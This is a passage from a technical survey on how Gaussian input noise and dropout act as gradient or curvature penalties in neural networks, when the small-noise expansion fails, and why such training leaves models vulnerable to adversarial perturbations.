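The loss L = 1 − exp(−‖x‖²/(2r²)) is zero at a training input at the origin and rises toward 1 over a distance of about r in every direction. Suppose the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ = r/10 in each of the d input dimensions. The second-order formula gives an added loss of dσ²/(2r²), while the exact value is 1 − (1 + σ²/r²)^(−d/2).

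| Input coordinates d | Added loss, second-order formula | Added loss, exact |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| 784 | 3.9 | 0.98 |
| 3,072 | 15.4 | 1.00 |

The formula is almost exact in one dimension, but with 3,072 coordinates it gives a loss 15 times larger than the maximum possible loss. In this example, the fourth-order term is about dσ²/(4r²) times the second-order term, so the expansion is accurate only when the noise vector's length is small compared with r.

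If the loss instead depends on a single direction, the noise along that direction has standard deviation σ however many other coordinates there are, so adding inputs does no harm. Trained networks presumably lie between these cases, and we can't tell where from the number of pixels alone. Adding noise to the weights raises a related problem. According to *Explicit Regularization in Overparametrized Models via Noise Injection* (2023), small perturbations of the weights act as an explicit regularizer in simple models but can make the variance explode in very wide networks, unless each layer receives its own independent perturbation.

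Dimension also affects the fourth-order formula. Rifai and colleagues derived a version that keeps only the terms in which the same coordinate appears four times, reasoning that different coordinates of the noise are independent. But the average of ξᵢ²ξⱼ² for two different coordinates is σ⁴, not zero. For 784-pixel images, the sum in Δ²L has 784 terms of the kind they kept and 613,872 mixed terms they left out. They also gave each term they kept a third of its correct weight, since the average of ξᵢ⁴ for Gaussian noise is 3σ⁴. Their formula can therefore greatly understate how strongly noise alone penalizes curvature.

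### A kink within reach of the noise

Grandvalet and colleagues found that the quality of the Taylor approximation depends on how smooth the network is globally. Derivatives at x describe the network only near x, but Gaussian noise sometimes moves the input much further away.

A single ReLU, f(x) = max(0, x), with target 0 shows the problem. At x = −0.1, the output and all its derivatives are zero, so every term of the series is zero and adding more terms cannot help. But noise with σ = 0.1 pushes the input above zero about 16% of the time, making the average squared output about 0.00075. At x = 0.1, the same noise raises the average squared output by 0.00925, while the second-order formula predicts 0.01.

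These two errors are equal and opposite. If the inputs lie evenly on both sides of the kink and the target is 0, the formula gives the right average even though it is wrong at each point. A small training set lacks this balance, and a network can place its kinks just beyond the training points, where the penalty does not account for them.

In a wide layer, noise almost always pushes some units across their kinks. If the inputs to 1,000 ReLU units follow a bell curve, and the noise reaching each unit is a tenth as large as the curve's spread, each draw of noise switches about 32 of the units on or off.

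For squared error, an exact formula avoids derivatives altogether. If f̄(x) is the average of f(x + ξ) over the noise, then for noise of any size

average of (f(x + ξ) − t)² = (f̄(x) − t)² + variance of f(x + ξ).

Training with noise thus fits a smoothed copy of the network to the targets and penalizes variance in the output. For the ReLU unit at −0.1, f̄ is 0.0083, and nearly all of the 0.00075 is variance. Kolomvaki, Liao and colleagues use the simple closed form of a smoothed ReLU to derive the exact penalty for two-layer networks whose inputs are multiplied by noise (*How a little Gaussian dust changes how a network learns*). Their proof does not require the noise to be small, but it does not cover deeper networks.

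### Two training points and a kernel average

The gradient penalty can also fail for a perfectly smooth network if the training set is finite. Koistinen and Holmström worked out which function minimizes the noisy squared error when nothing limits its shape. A noisy input at x might have come from any of the training points, though more probably from a near one. The best prediction at x is therefore the average of all the targets, weighted by how likely each training point is to have produced x:

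m(x) = Σᵢ tᵢ K((x − xᵢ)/σ) / Σᵢ K((x − xᵢ)/σ),

where K is the Gaussian bell curve. Statisticians know this as the Nadaraya–Watson kernel regression estimator.

Suppose the training set is the two points (0, 0) and (1, 1), with σ = 0.5. At x = 0, the first point has weight 1 and the second has weight exp(−2) = 0.135, so the prediction is 0.135/1.135, or about 0.12. The ideal function under noise is off by about 0.12 at both points and has a slope of about 0.42 there.

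A flexible network can instead fit both points exactly with zero slope at each, which makes its clean loss and gradient penalty both zero. Many functions do this, including the curve 3x² − 2x³ and a near-step that is flat at 0 until just before the midpoint and flat at 1 just after it. The penalty is the same for both, but the average squared error on noisy inputs is about 0.16 for the near-step and 2.6 for the curve, which runs far from the targets outside the interval from 0 to 1. The kernel average has an error of 0.11.

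Weaker noise makes the ideal function steeper midway between the training points. In this example, m(x) is an S-shaped curve whose slope at the midpoint is 1/(4σ²), which is 1 at σ = 0.5 and 25 at σ = 0.1. With very weak noise, the function approaches a step, where each input gets the target of its nearest training point. A Tikhonov penalty on the squared slope over the whole interval would instead favour a straight line. The theorem's assumptions of small noise and unlimited data therefore interact, because noise can smooth across the gaps between training points only if those gaps are small compared with σ.

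Real networks cannot represent every function, and Koistinen and Holmström compared them with kernel regression. In their first experiment, a network with 40 weights learned a sine curve from 40 noisy measurements. Over 100 repetitions, its mean squared distance from the true curve was 0.0218 with ordinary training and 0.0104 with noise added to both inputs and targets. For kernel regression, it was about 0.004.

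The order reversed in the second experiment. The task was to separate two overlapping classes in four dimensions, with noise only on the inputs. With 44 training examples, the error rate was 28.1% for ordinary training, 18.9% for noise training and about 20% for kernel regression. The best possible rule has an error rate of 11.6%. The network's limited flexibility seems to have helped.

The noise in this second experiment was large. Koistinen and Holmström set it by cross-validation, which tests candidate values on held-out examples, and its standard deviation came to roughly 80% of each class's spread. With 176 examples, it was still about two-thirds of the spread. The noise that most helps a network on a small dataset may therefore be much too strong for the small-noise expansion that explains its effect.

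### Networks trained both ways

In the simplest comparison, Rifai and colleagues trained networks on MNIST and USPS, two datasets of handwritten digits, and on a version of MNIST with only black and white pixels. The hidden units used the smooth tanh function, and the noise that worked best had a standard deviation of 0.1 on pixel values from 0 to 1. The table gives the percentage of test images that each network misclassified.

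| Training | MNIST | Black-and-white MNIST | USPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.82% | 2.01% | 5.74% |
| Weight decay | 1.66% | 2.20% | 5.6% |
| Input noise | 1.33% | 1.7% | 4.85% |
| Gradient penalty | 1.31% | 1.65% | 4.85% |
| Noise and gradient penalty | 1.19% | 1.51% | 4.6% |

Noise and the gradient penalty perform almost identically, and both clearly beat weight decay. On the 10,000 MNIST test images, the error counts for noise and the penalty differ by two. The equivalence predicts this result, though similar error rates do not prove that the networks learned the same function.

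The last row is harder to reconcile with a full equivalence. If the penalty could fully replace noise, combining the two should not improve results once each is at its best strength. The combination classified only 12 more MNIST images correctly, which could be chance, but it came first on all three datasets. Grandvalet and colleagues had suggested 14 years earlier that mixing noise with a smoothness penalty might help. Rifai and colleagues attribute the gain to an extra penalty on second derivatives. They also found that ReLU units benefited less from noise than from the penalty alone.

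Camuto and colleagues compared noise with an explicit penalty throughout training. They trained some networks with noise of variance 0.1 added to the input and every hidden layer, and others without noise but with a penalty that sums the squared slopes of the output with respect to each of those layers. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, the test loss changed in nearly the same way under both methods, for convolutional networks and for four-layer dense ones. In a small network, the curvature of the loss with respect to the weights also developed similarly. This agreement over the course of training is stronger evidence than a matching final error rate, and it covers more of training than their measurements of the leftover terms, which stopped early. But because they added noise to every layer, the comparison does not isolate the effect of input noise.

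They also explain the penalty in terms of frequency. The slope of a sine wave of a given height is proportional to its frequency, so a penalty on the squared slope grows with the square of the frequency. To test this, they trained six-layer ReLU networks on sums of sine waves with 5 to 50 cycles per unit of input. The networks trained with noise learned functions with weaker high-frequency components than those trained without it. Layers nearer the output learned smoother functions than earlier layers, because the penalty counts the later layers' slopes more often.

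The noise in the sine experiment had a standard deviation of 0.32, which is larger than the slowest wave's period of 0.2. The second-order theory correctly predicts the direction of the effect, but it can't be expected to predict its size.

An explicit penalty is also deterministic at each training step, whereas each draw of noise changes the loss at random and has a smoothing effect only on average. For f(x) = 3x at x = 1 with target 0 and σ = 0.1, noise increases the loss by 0.045 on average, but a single draw typically changes it by about 0.9 in either direction. Averaging about 400 draws reduces these fluctuations to the size of the average increase. When the network fits the point exactly, the fluctuations from a single draw are already about that size.

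Camuto, Wang and colleagues (2021) found in *Asymmetric Heavy Tails and Implicit Bias in Gaussian Noise Injections* that these fluctuations aren't Gaussian, even when the injected noise is. The gradient for a weight multiplies the error by the unit's input, and both contain the noise, so the gradient contains products of Gaussian variables. Such products take large values more often than a Gaussian does and can be skewed. In their analysis, this randomness can pull training away from the minima of the averaged loss. In their experiments with dense and convolutional networks, training with actual noise performed worse than training with only its averaged effect, so an explicit penalty might sometimes be better than noise. However, noise adds almost no computation, while a penalty requires derivatives of the network's slopes for every output. Campbell and colleagues avoid some of that computation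 by estimating the slope from how much the output changes under a small perturbation of the input.

*On the Inherent Regularization Effects of Noise Injection During Training*, by Dhifallah and Lu, gives the most precise result for noise that is not small. It analyses the random feature model with several noisy copies of each training input. As the model and dataset grow large, and then the number of copies does too, training and test errors approach those of a model trained on clean inputs with the uneven ridge penalty described earlier and a new nonlinear function in the hidden layer. Averaging the old function over the noise gives one that meets the paper's conditions for the new function, so the result has the same form as the exact formula above, with a smoothed network and a penalty on variance.

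The proof depends on a conjecture that certain nonlinear features behave like Gaussian variables, which Dhifallah and Lu support with simulations. In one simulation, the noise had the same spread as the inputs, each input had 180 noisy copies, and the predicted errors closely matched the simulated ones. The hidden units returned only the sign of their input. Their slope is zero everywhere except at the jump, so a gradient penalty computed at the training points would be zero, yet the noise still regularized the model. A penalty can replace strong noise in this setting, but it must account for how the noise smooths the network.

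The argument for dropping the curvature term in overparametrized networks requires the model to fit its training data exactly, and their analysis also shows how noise makes this harder. Without noise, the model can fit all its training data once it has as many features as examples. With ℓ noisy copies of each example, it needs about ℓ times as many features. Drawing new noise at every step is equivalent to having unlimited copies, so no finite model of this kind can fit them all.

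### Recent work that relies on the equivalence

Papers from 2025 and 2026 often derive the second-order penalty to explain why a new kind of noise works, without training a network on the penalty. Jacobsen and colleagues note that data often lie near a curved surface, or manifold, with far fewer dimensions than the input space. Ordinary noise mostly pushes points off this surface. Noise along the surface's tangent directions penalizes the slope only in those directions, again assuming the network fits the training data.

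The experiments used 200 training points on each of several surfaces in three dimensions (40 on one of them), with the noise strength tuned for each method. On the Swiss roll, a sheet rolled up into a spiral, ordinary noise left the test error unchanged from training without noise. Tangent noise reduced the error to 62% of that level, and noise that follows the curved surface reduced it to 47%. Ordinary noise can move a point from one layer of the roll to the next, where the target is different, so it averages over largely unrelated targets. On a thin ring, none of the four kinds of noise improved on training without noise.

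The experiment has no network trained with an explicit penalty, so it does not test the equivalence directly, but it suggests limits to the small-noise theory. Tangent noise and surface-following noise have the same penalty when the noise is weak and the fit is exact, so that penalty cannot explain the gap between 62% and 47%, if the gap is real. With five runs per method, each figure is uncertain by about 6 or 7 points.

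*Interleaved Noise Injection Improves Clean, Corrupted, and OOD Performance* alternates between clean and noisy data during training, typically with one noisy pass for every five clean ones. On CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes, Gaussian noise on this schedule lowered the error on clean images from 25.7% to 24.9%. It also lowered the mean error on images with common corruptions, such as blur or snow, from 52.6% to 47.5%. A vision transformer fine-tuned on ImageNet improved on both measures too.

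The paper too invokes the equivalence without testing it, because none of the training methods it compares with noise penalizes the network's slope with respect to its input. Its second-order expansion is also doubtful at the noise strengths it uses. For impulse noise, the derivation drops all terms that involve two different pixels because they scale with the square of the share of pixels replaced. But that share goes up to 0.65, and pairs of pixels vastly outnumber single pixels, so the dropped terms may not be small. The paper partly attributes its gains to switching between clean and noisy data, which it says helps training escape poor local minima. A fixed penalty would not reproduce that effect.

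Language models cannot add Gaussian noise to words, but they can add it to embeddings, the vectors that represent words and symbols inside the model. *PRISM* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) adds it only to the embeddings of special tokens, such as formatting markers, both in training and when the model generates text. The model is trained on several different good answers to each prompt. The paper derives the usual second-order term, cites Bishop and describes the noise as a principled regularizer. But the noise is mainly meant to lead the model to different answers on different draws, which requires the model's output to change with the noise.

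Xu and colleagues ran ablations, which remove one ingredient at a time, to separate the effect of noise during training from its effect during generation. On a story-writing benchmark, a Qwen model trained on the same varied answers without any noise scored 41.8 out of 100 for quality. With noise only during training, it scored 45.4, and with noise during both training and generation, it scored 51.0. Xu and colleagues conclude from the second gain that the noise works as a signal during generation rather than as a regularizer whose effect is already in the weights. The first gain suggests that training with noise did leave some benefit in the weights, as regularization would. They did not train a model with a gradient penalty on the embeddings, so it is unknown whether one would produce the same benefit.

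## Does dropout act as the same kind of penalty?

Hinton and colleagues introduced dropout in 2012 to reduce overfitting. At each training step, it sets randomly chosen inputs or hidden units to zero and scales up the rest. At test time, the network uses all of them. Like Gaussian noise, dropout leaves each input unchanged on average, so the same expansion applies. It again produces a penalty on squared slopes, but the penalty on each slope now also grows with the square of the corresponding input.

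### Noise in proportion to the input

In this section δ is the probability of dropping an input, not an adversarial perturbation. Dropout replaces the input xⱼ with 0 with probability δ, and with xⱼ/(1 − δ) otherwise. The average is still xⱼ, and the variance is

xⱼ²/(1 − δ) − xⱼ² = xⱼ² δ/(1 − δ).

Dropout is therefore multiplicative noise, scaling each input by a random factor with mean 1 and variance δ/(1 − δ). Gaussian input noise has the same variance σ² whatever the input's value, whereas dropout perturbs large inputs strongly and leaves zeros unchanged. At δ = 0.5 the factor is either 0 or 2, so the noise on an input has a standard deviation equal to the input's magnitude.

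Using this variance in place of σ² in the second-order formula for squared error gives an added loss of

½ · δ/(1 − δ) · Σⱼ xⱼ² [ (∂f/∂xⱼ)² + (f − t) ∂²f/∂xⱼ² ].

Dropout thus has its own gradient penalty and curvature term, and the earlier arguments for neglecting the curvature term still apply. But the small-noise assumption is harder to defend, because dropout at the usual rates changes each input by an amount comparable to the input's value. The formula is therefore reliable only if the dropped inputs together change the output little.

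### The penalty for generalized linear models

Wager and colleagues avoid the curvature term by studying generalized linear models, a family that includes linear and logistic regression. If β is the vector of weights and y the target, the loss on one example is, apart from a term that does not depend on β,

A(x·β) − y(x·β).

The convex function A determines the type of model, with A(z) = z²/2 for linear regression and A(z) = ln(1 + e^z) for logistic regression. The target multiplies only the input's product with β, and dropout does not change the average of that product. If x̃ is the input x after dropout, the added loss is therefore exactly the average of A(x̃·β) minus A(x·β). It does not depend on the target, and because A is convex, it is never negative, whatever the residual.

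Expanding A to second order and summing over the training examples gives the dropout penalty:

½ · δ/(1 − δ) · Σ A''(x·β) Σⱼ xⱼ²βⱼ².

The outer sum runs over examples and the inner one over features. The factor A'' is 1 for linear regression and p(1 − p) for logistic regression, where p is the predicted probability. (The paper's separate formula for the variance contains a stray ½, but its penalty is correct.)

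The penalty needs no targets, so unlabelled examples can help to estimate it. Wager and colleagues tested this on six document classification tasks, training logistic regression with the quadratic penalty instead of dropping words. The penalty gave higher accuracy than weight decay on all six tasks, and unlabelled text helped on five. On a collection of film reviews, accuracy was 87.14% with weight decay, 88.70% with the penalty, and 89.21% when unlabelled reviews contributed to the penalty.

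### Linear regression

For linear regression, additive noise penalizes all squared weights equally, while the dropout penalty multiplies each squared weight by the mean square of its feature. If all features have the same mean square, both methods are ordinary ridge regression. Only the additive-noise penalty depends on the units of measurement. Expressing a length in centimetres instead of metres makes the feature 100 times larger and its weight 100 times smaller, which leaves the dropout penalty unchanged.

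Blanchet, Kang and colleagues (2020), in *Dropout Training is Distributionally Robust Optimal*, give the weights that dropout produces with unlimited data:

β = (M + δ/(1 − δ) · diag(M))⁻¹ c.

Here M contains the average products of pairs of features, diag(M) keeps only its diagonal, and c contains the average product of each feature with the target. If the features are uncorrelated, dropout multiplies every weight by 1 − δ, so δ = 0.5 halves them all, whereas additive noise mostly shrinks the weights of features with a small mean square.

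Dropout shrinks the combined weight of redundant features less than it shrinks the weight of a single feature. With δ = 0.5, two identical features each keep a third of the weight that a single feature would have without dropout, so together they keep two thirds. Ten identical features together keep 91%. The shrinkage persists as data accumulate, so Blanchet and colleagues recommend lowering δ in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of training examples.

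### Rare features in logistic regression

The two kinds of noise differ more in logistic regression. Under additive noise, the penalty on each weight increases with the model's uncertainty on every example, while under dropout it increases only with the uncertainty on examples where that weight's feature is active.

In an example with 100 documents and δ = 0.5, two features each have weight β = 3 and value 1 when active. The rare feature appears in four documents, where the model's predicted probability is 0.98, so its penalty is 4 × ½ × 9 × 0.98 × 0.02, or about 0.35. The common feature appears in all 100 documents, where other features leave the predicted probability at 0.5, so its penalty is 100 × ½ × 9 × 0.25 = 112.5. The common feature's penalty is about 319 times as large, with a factor of 25 from its frequency and almost 13 from the greater uncertainty of the predictions.

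The table compares these penalties with others. The row for additive noise is calculated assuming that the model predicts 0.5 on the 96 documents without the rare feature. The last row gives the true loss averaged over dropout applied only to the feature in question.

| Penalty | Rare feature | Common feature |
|---|---|---|
| Weight decay, ½β² | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Additive noise, σ = 1 | 108 | 112.5 |
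| Dropout, second-order formula | 0.35 | 112.5 |
| Dropout, exact | 0.61 | 85.5 |

The exact values follow the same pattern, but the ratio falls from 319 to about 141. The quadratic formula overestimates the penalty near p = 0.5 and underestimates it for very confident predictions, a bias that Wager and colleagues also describe.

Helmbold and Long (2014) proved in *On the Inductive Bias of Dropout* that the dropout penalty for linear classifiers can also stay bounded as a weight grows. For a single feature with x = 1 and δ = 0.5, the exact penalty approaches ½ ln 2, about 0.35, as β grows, while weight decay would increase without limit. They also found that the penalty can fall as a weight increases from zero and need not be convex, although the full loss with dropout is convex.

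In logistic regression, dropout weights the penalty on each βⱼ² by the Fisher information for weight j, Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)xᵢⱼ², which measures how sharply the loss curves when that weight changes. The full penalty is the sum of these weighted terms multiplied by ½δ/(1 − δ). In the example, the information is 0.078 for the rare feature and 25 for the common one. Dividing each feature by the square root of its information and then applying ordinary weight decay would give the same penalty. Dropout therefore allows a large weight where the data provide little information about its size, provided that the feature leads to confident predictions.

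To test this, Wager and colleagues simulated 50 useful features, each active 4% of the time, and 1,000 irrelevant features that were always active. They gave all features the same mean square so that rescaling alone could not explain a difference. Each of the 100 runs used 75 training examples, δ = 0.9 for dropout, and a tuned strength for weight decay. On test examples with active useful features, accuracy was 0.73 with dropout and 0.66 with weight decay. Over all test examples, the accuracies were lower, at 0.55 and 0.53, because most examples contained no useful signal.

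Dropout favours rare, informative features only when they appear with others that support the same prediction, since the model can then be confident. This is in tension with the usual explanation that dropout works by preventing units from relying on each other.

### A penalty and noisy updates in deep networks

In a deep network, each hidden layer is the input to the layers above it, so dropout on that layer adds a similar penalty. Wei, Kakade and Ma (2020), in *The Implicit and Explicit Regularization Effects of Dropout*, drop the curvature term and obtain

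½ · δ/(1 − δ) · Σ over layers Σⱼ hⱼ² (JᵀHJ)ⱼⱼ,

where hⱼ is the value of hidden unit j, J is the Jacobian of the logits with respect to that layer, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the logits. With two classes and a single logit a, each term is hⱼ² p(1 − p)(∂a/∂hⱼ)², the logistic penalty with a slope in place of a weight. (The paper prints the factor as δ/(δ − 1), which has the wrong sign.)

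The factor hⱼ² makes this penalty harder to reduce by rescaling weights than the penalty from additive noise. Suppose the weights into a ReLU unit are doubled and the weights out of it are halved. The network computes the same function, but fixed additive noise on the unit has half its former effect on the output. Dropout noise doubles with the unit's value, so its effect on the output is unchanged. The dropout penalty depends on the product of incoming and outgoing weights. According to a literature survey in *Asymptotics of Stochastic Gradient Descent with Dropout Regularization in Linear Models* (2024), averaging over dropout in networks with one hidden layer leads to a penalty on the nuclear norm (the sum of a matrix's singular values), which favours low-rank solutions.

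Dropout also makes each training step noisier, and Wei and colleagues separated this effect from the penalty. Ordinary dropout draws one random mask per example to choose which units to drop. They instead averaged the loss over k masks before each update. This leaves the expected loss, and hence the penalty, unchanged but divides the variance the masks add to the update by k. If only the penalty mattered, changing k should make no difference.

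Averaging each update over more dropout masks sharply worsened performance on held-out text for LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, trained as language models on two small text collections, Penn Treebank and WikiText-2. Wei and colleagues then added mean-zero random noise to the averaged updates. They made the noise from the difference between the gradients for two masks, scaled to restore the lost variance. This recovered the performance of ordinary dropout.

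This noise comes from the first-order term of the expansion. A single mask changes the loss by roughly Σⱼ ηⱼhⱼ ∂L/∂hⱼ, where ηⱼ is the mask's random factor minus 1. The sum averages to zero, but its gradient with respect to the weights still changes every individual update. Wei and colleagues generated noise from this formula and combined it with their penalty. The table gives results on Penn Treebank in perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per word (lower is better).

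| Training | Best validation perplexity |
|---|---|
| Weight decay | 112.04 |
| Penalty alone | 84.52 |
| Ordinary dropout | 73.76 |
| Penalty and generated noise | 72.99 |

The penalty gives most of the improvement over weight decay, and the two ingredients together match dropout but take about three times as long to compute. For these language models, matching dropout also required H, which weights the penalty by the model's uncertainty. Replacing H with the identity matrix gives a plain gradient penalty, which penalizes the slopes of all logits equally. Even after careful tuning, this penalty gave a perplexity of 108.76, hardly better than weight decay.

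The effect of noisy updates disappeared on WikiText-103, which is more than a hundred times larger than Penn Treebank. A Transformer-XL model reached a perplexity of 23.39 with ordinary dropout, which uses one mask per example, 23.13 with two masks and 23.14 with four. It reached 29.45 without regularization and 24.12 with the penalty alone, so the penalty accounted for nearly all of dropout's benefit. On a fifth of the data, four masks did slightly worse than one, at 47.40 against 46.05.

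### Very wide networks

By contrast, Chizat, Marion and Yesbay (2025), in *Phase Diagram of Dropout for Two-Layer Neural Networks in the Mean-Field Regime*, found that for a fixed dropout rate δ, the penalty vanishes as the network widens. Their network's output is the average of the contributions of n hidden units. With squared error, dropout on those units adds exactly ½ · δ/(1 − δ) · 1/n times the mean squared contribution. At δ = 0.5 and n = 1,000, the factor is 1/2,000. The penalty shrinks with width because the units' independent perturbations mostly cancel in the average.

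The penalty survives only if dropout leaves a limited number of units active at each step, however wide the network is. But dropout scales up the updates of the remaining units by 1/(1 − δ), and under this condition that factor grows in proportion to the width n. The learning rate must therefore shrink at least as fast as 1/n, a requirement that Chizat and colleagues call impractical. At larger learning rates, dropout's only remaining effect in the limit of large n is equivalent to computing the full network's gradients and then randomly discarding the updates to some units. If the penalty is useful, they suggest adding it directly to the loss.

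These results need not contradict those of Wei and colleagues. The theorem concerns infinitely wide two-layer networks with bounded smooth units and a particular scaling, while the Transformer-XL had finite width and many layers. But the theorem shows that a penalty that works well at one network size may not explain dropout at another.

### Choosing which weights to drop, and when

LeJeune, Javadi and Baraniuk (2021), in *The Flip Side of the Reweighted Coin*, drop weights instead of units, which makes no difference in linear regression, and let each weight have its own probability αⱼ of surviving. For features with mean square 1, the penalty is

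½ Σⱼ (1/αⱼ − 1) wⱼ².

This is Tikhonov regularization with a separate strength for each weight. *Singular-limit analysis of gradient descent with noise injection* (2024) finds a related weighted penalty for a model that is linear in its inputs but not in its weights. In that penalty, each feature's mean square sets the strength.

Adaptive dropout methods change the survival probability αⱼ during training, usually dropping small weights more often. Suppose that αⱼ = |wⱼ|/(|wⱼ| + λ). With λ = 0.1, a weight of 1 survives 91% of the time and a weight of 0.01 only 9%. The factor 1/αⱼ − 1 is then λ/|wⱼ|, so the penalty pulls on each weight with force λ, whatever the weight's size. The lasso penalty λ|wⱼ|, which statisticians use to set weights exactly to zero, has the same pull. LeJeune and colleagues prove that in linear regression, if the survival probability rises smoothly with the size of the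 weight, adaptive dropout corresponds to a fixed penalty that grows more slowly than the square of the weight and so favours sparse solutions. In deep networks the correspondence is not exact, but they found that one adaptive method, variational dropout, behaved much like training directly with its equivalent penalty.

The best dropout rate can also change during training. Mignacco and Mori (2025), in *A statistical physics framework for optimal learning*, calculated the best schedule for a network with two hidden units learning from the noisy outputs of a simpler network. The schedule starts without dropout and gradually increases it, which a penalty of constant strength would not reproduce. Early on, the units learn the true pattern fastest when both stay active. Later, label noise pushes them towards the same errors, and dropout reduces this correlation by sometimes training one without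 the other. With noisier labels, dropout should start sooner and increase more sharply.

Gaussian multiplicative noise allows a closer comparison with input noise. In *Convergence Analysis of Two-Layer Neural Networks under Gaussian Input Masking*, Kolomvaki, Liao and colleagues (2026) multiply every input by a Gaussian factor with mean 1 and standard deviation κ. At κ = 1, this noise has the same variance as dropout with δ = 0.5. The penalty they derive for two-layer ReLU networks is approximately ½κ² Σⱼ xⱼ²(∂f/∂xⱼ)², where the derivatives are those of the smoothed network. The approximation is weakest when a hidden unit is close to its kink. They also prove that training a sufficiently wide network with a weak form of this noise reduces the clean loss at a steady rate, down to a floor that is lower for smaller κ.

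### Inputs that are zero

When an input xⱼ is already zero, dropping it changes nothing. The factor xⱼ² is then zero, so dropout does not penalize the network's sensitivity to that input. This matters for robustness because an adversary can still change the input.

Suppose an image has 500 black pixels with value 0, and the output rises with slope 0.1 in each of them. These pixels add nothing to the dropout penalty. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1 would add ½ × 0.01 × 500 × 0.01 = 0.025 to the loss through the gradient penalty. An adversary who brightens each of these pixels by 0.03 raises the output by 1.5.

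Other images may constrain the same slopes if those pixels are bright in them. But if a pixel is black in every training image, the gradient for the first-layer weights attached to it is always zero. Those weights keep their random initial values, with or without dropout, whereas additive noise would shrink them. Hidden layers have the same gap, because dropout does not perturb a ReLU unit that is off, although a change to the input may switch it on.

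The difference between the two penalties also depends on which input value is coded as zero. Many practitioners subtract each pixel's average value before training. Dropout then leaves pixels at their average value unchanged, instead of black pixels. Additive noise does not depend on this choice, because shifting the inputs does not change the variance of the noise.

Dropout does provide a guarantee against one kind of opponent. Blanchet and colleagues describe a game in which the opponent multiplies each feature by an independent random factor and chooses the factor's distribution, which must have mean 1 and lie between 0 and 1/(1 − δ). Because the loss of a generalized linear model is convex, the average loss is highest when the factor takes only the two extreme values, and with mean 1 that distribution is exactly dropout. Training with dropout therefore minimizes the average loss under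 the most harmful distribution allowed.

This guarantee is much weaker than adversarial robustness. An adversary with an ℓ∞ limit of ε can choose the exact change to each feature, coordinate changes across features and alter features whose value is zero. The opponent here can do none of these and only sets the probabilities of the changes.

### Dropout under attack

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020), Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues directly measured the effect of dropout on adversarial robustness. They trained networks with and without dropout on SVHN (δ = 0.5) and CIFAR-10 (δ = 0.2). The table gives accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.031. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training that penalizes changes in the output under the worst perturbation it finds, and β sets the strength of that penalty.

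| Training | SVHN, no dropout | SVHN, dropout | CIFAR-10, no dropout | CIFAR-10, dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.66% | 1.52% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Adversarial | 54.17% | 57.90% | 43.51% | 43.07% |
| TRADES, β = 3 | 54.37% | 62.41% | 46.63% | 49.01% |

Dropout alone gave no protection. Yang and colleagues also measured local steepness by searching for the largest change in output per unit of perturbation within the attack limit. With ordinary training, dropout changed this value from 150 to 152 on SVHN and from 426 to 384 on CIFAR-10, while adversarial training without dropout reduced it to 17 and 26, respectively. An explicit gradient penalty reduced it to 29 on CIFAR-10 and gave 21% accuracy under attack, but lowered clean accuracy by 13 points. Dropout may penalize a weighted sum of squared slopes, but at these rates it left the networks far too steep to resist the attacks.

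Dropout was more useful when combined with robust training, which overfits. With TRADES on SVHN, accuracy under attack was 33 points higher on the training images than on the test images, and dropout reduced this gap to 8 points. It seems to have helped the robustness from TRADES generalize to new images, just as it helps ordinary accuracy generalize. However, dropout did not help adversarial training on CIFAR-10.

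Where dropout is placed may matter too. In *Single-step Adversarial training with Dropout Scheduling* (2020), which trains with a one-step attack that needs less computation, dropout in its usual place near the output did not help, but dropout after every nonlinear layer did.

Most other measurements of dropout alone agree with those of Yang and colleagues. *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense* (2018) reports that ResNet-20 networks trained with dropout were no more robust than the ordinary network. In a small comparison of four architectures on three datasets, *ROBY* (2020) found that the versions without a dropout layer were more robust. In *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), elShehaby and Matrawy tested networks that detect intrusions from features of network traffic. Dropout with δ = 0.5 made no clear difference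 to the success of three gradient-based attacks, and the 95% confidence intervals overlapped heavily.

By contrast, *Dropping Pixels for Adversarial Robustness* (2019) reports that randomly dropping input pixels made networks trained on traffic signs and CIFAR-10 more robust to ℓ2 and ℓ∞ perturbations, and to changes in a limited number of pixels, with a small loss of clean accuracy. But the method drops a large share of the pixels at test time as well as during training, so an attacker faces a network whose input is still random, whereas ordinary dropout leaves the network fixed at test time.

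## Why does a low average loss under noise leave the worst case open?

Input noise and dropout both penalize a network's slopes, yet networks trained with either one fail under adversarial attack. The first-order term in the Taylor expansion of the loss averages to zero under random noise, but an adversary chooses a perturbation that makes this term positive. With thousands of input coordinates, the worst-case loss becomes much higher than the average loss under noise, and noise strong enough to close this gap ruins the images.

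### The two penalties side by side

For a small perturbation δ of the input,

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + δ·∇L(x) + ½ δᵀHδ,

where H is here the Hessian of the loss with respect to the input. Averaging over noise removes the middle term and leaves an added loss of (σ²/2)ΔL. An adversary with an ℓ2 limit of ε takes a step of length ε along the gradient instead, which adds

ε‖∇L‖

at first order. Under an ℓ∞ limit, the adversary moves every coordinate by ε in whichever direction raises the loss. This adds ε‖∇L‖₁, where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. Halving the size of the perturbation halves the adversary's gain but quarters the effect of noise. For weak enough perturbations the adversary's term is therefore the larger one, unless the gradient of the loss is zero.

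For a linear model with squared error, both calculations are exact. If the residual is r, the error on the perturbed input is r + w·δ. Noise gives an average loss of r² + σ²‖w‖², as before. An ℓ2 adversary picks the δ that makes w·δ as large as possible with the same sign as r, and the loss becomes

(|r| + ε‖w‖)² = r² + 2ε|r|‖w‖ + ε²‖w‖².

With w = (3, 4), r = 1 and σ = ε = 0.1, the noisy loss is 1.25 and the adversarial loss is 2.25. The difference is the cross term 2ε|r|‖w‖, which averages to zero under noise. Relative to the clean loss of 1, noise adds 0.25 and the adversarial perturbation adds 1.25, which is 5 times as much. At σ = ε = 0.01, they add 0.0025 and 0.1025, and the ratio grows to 41.

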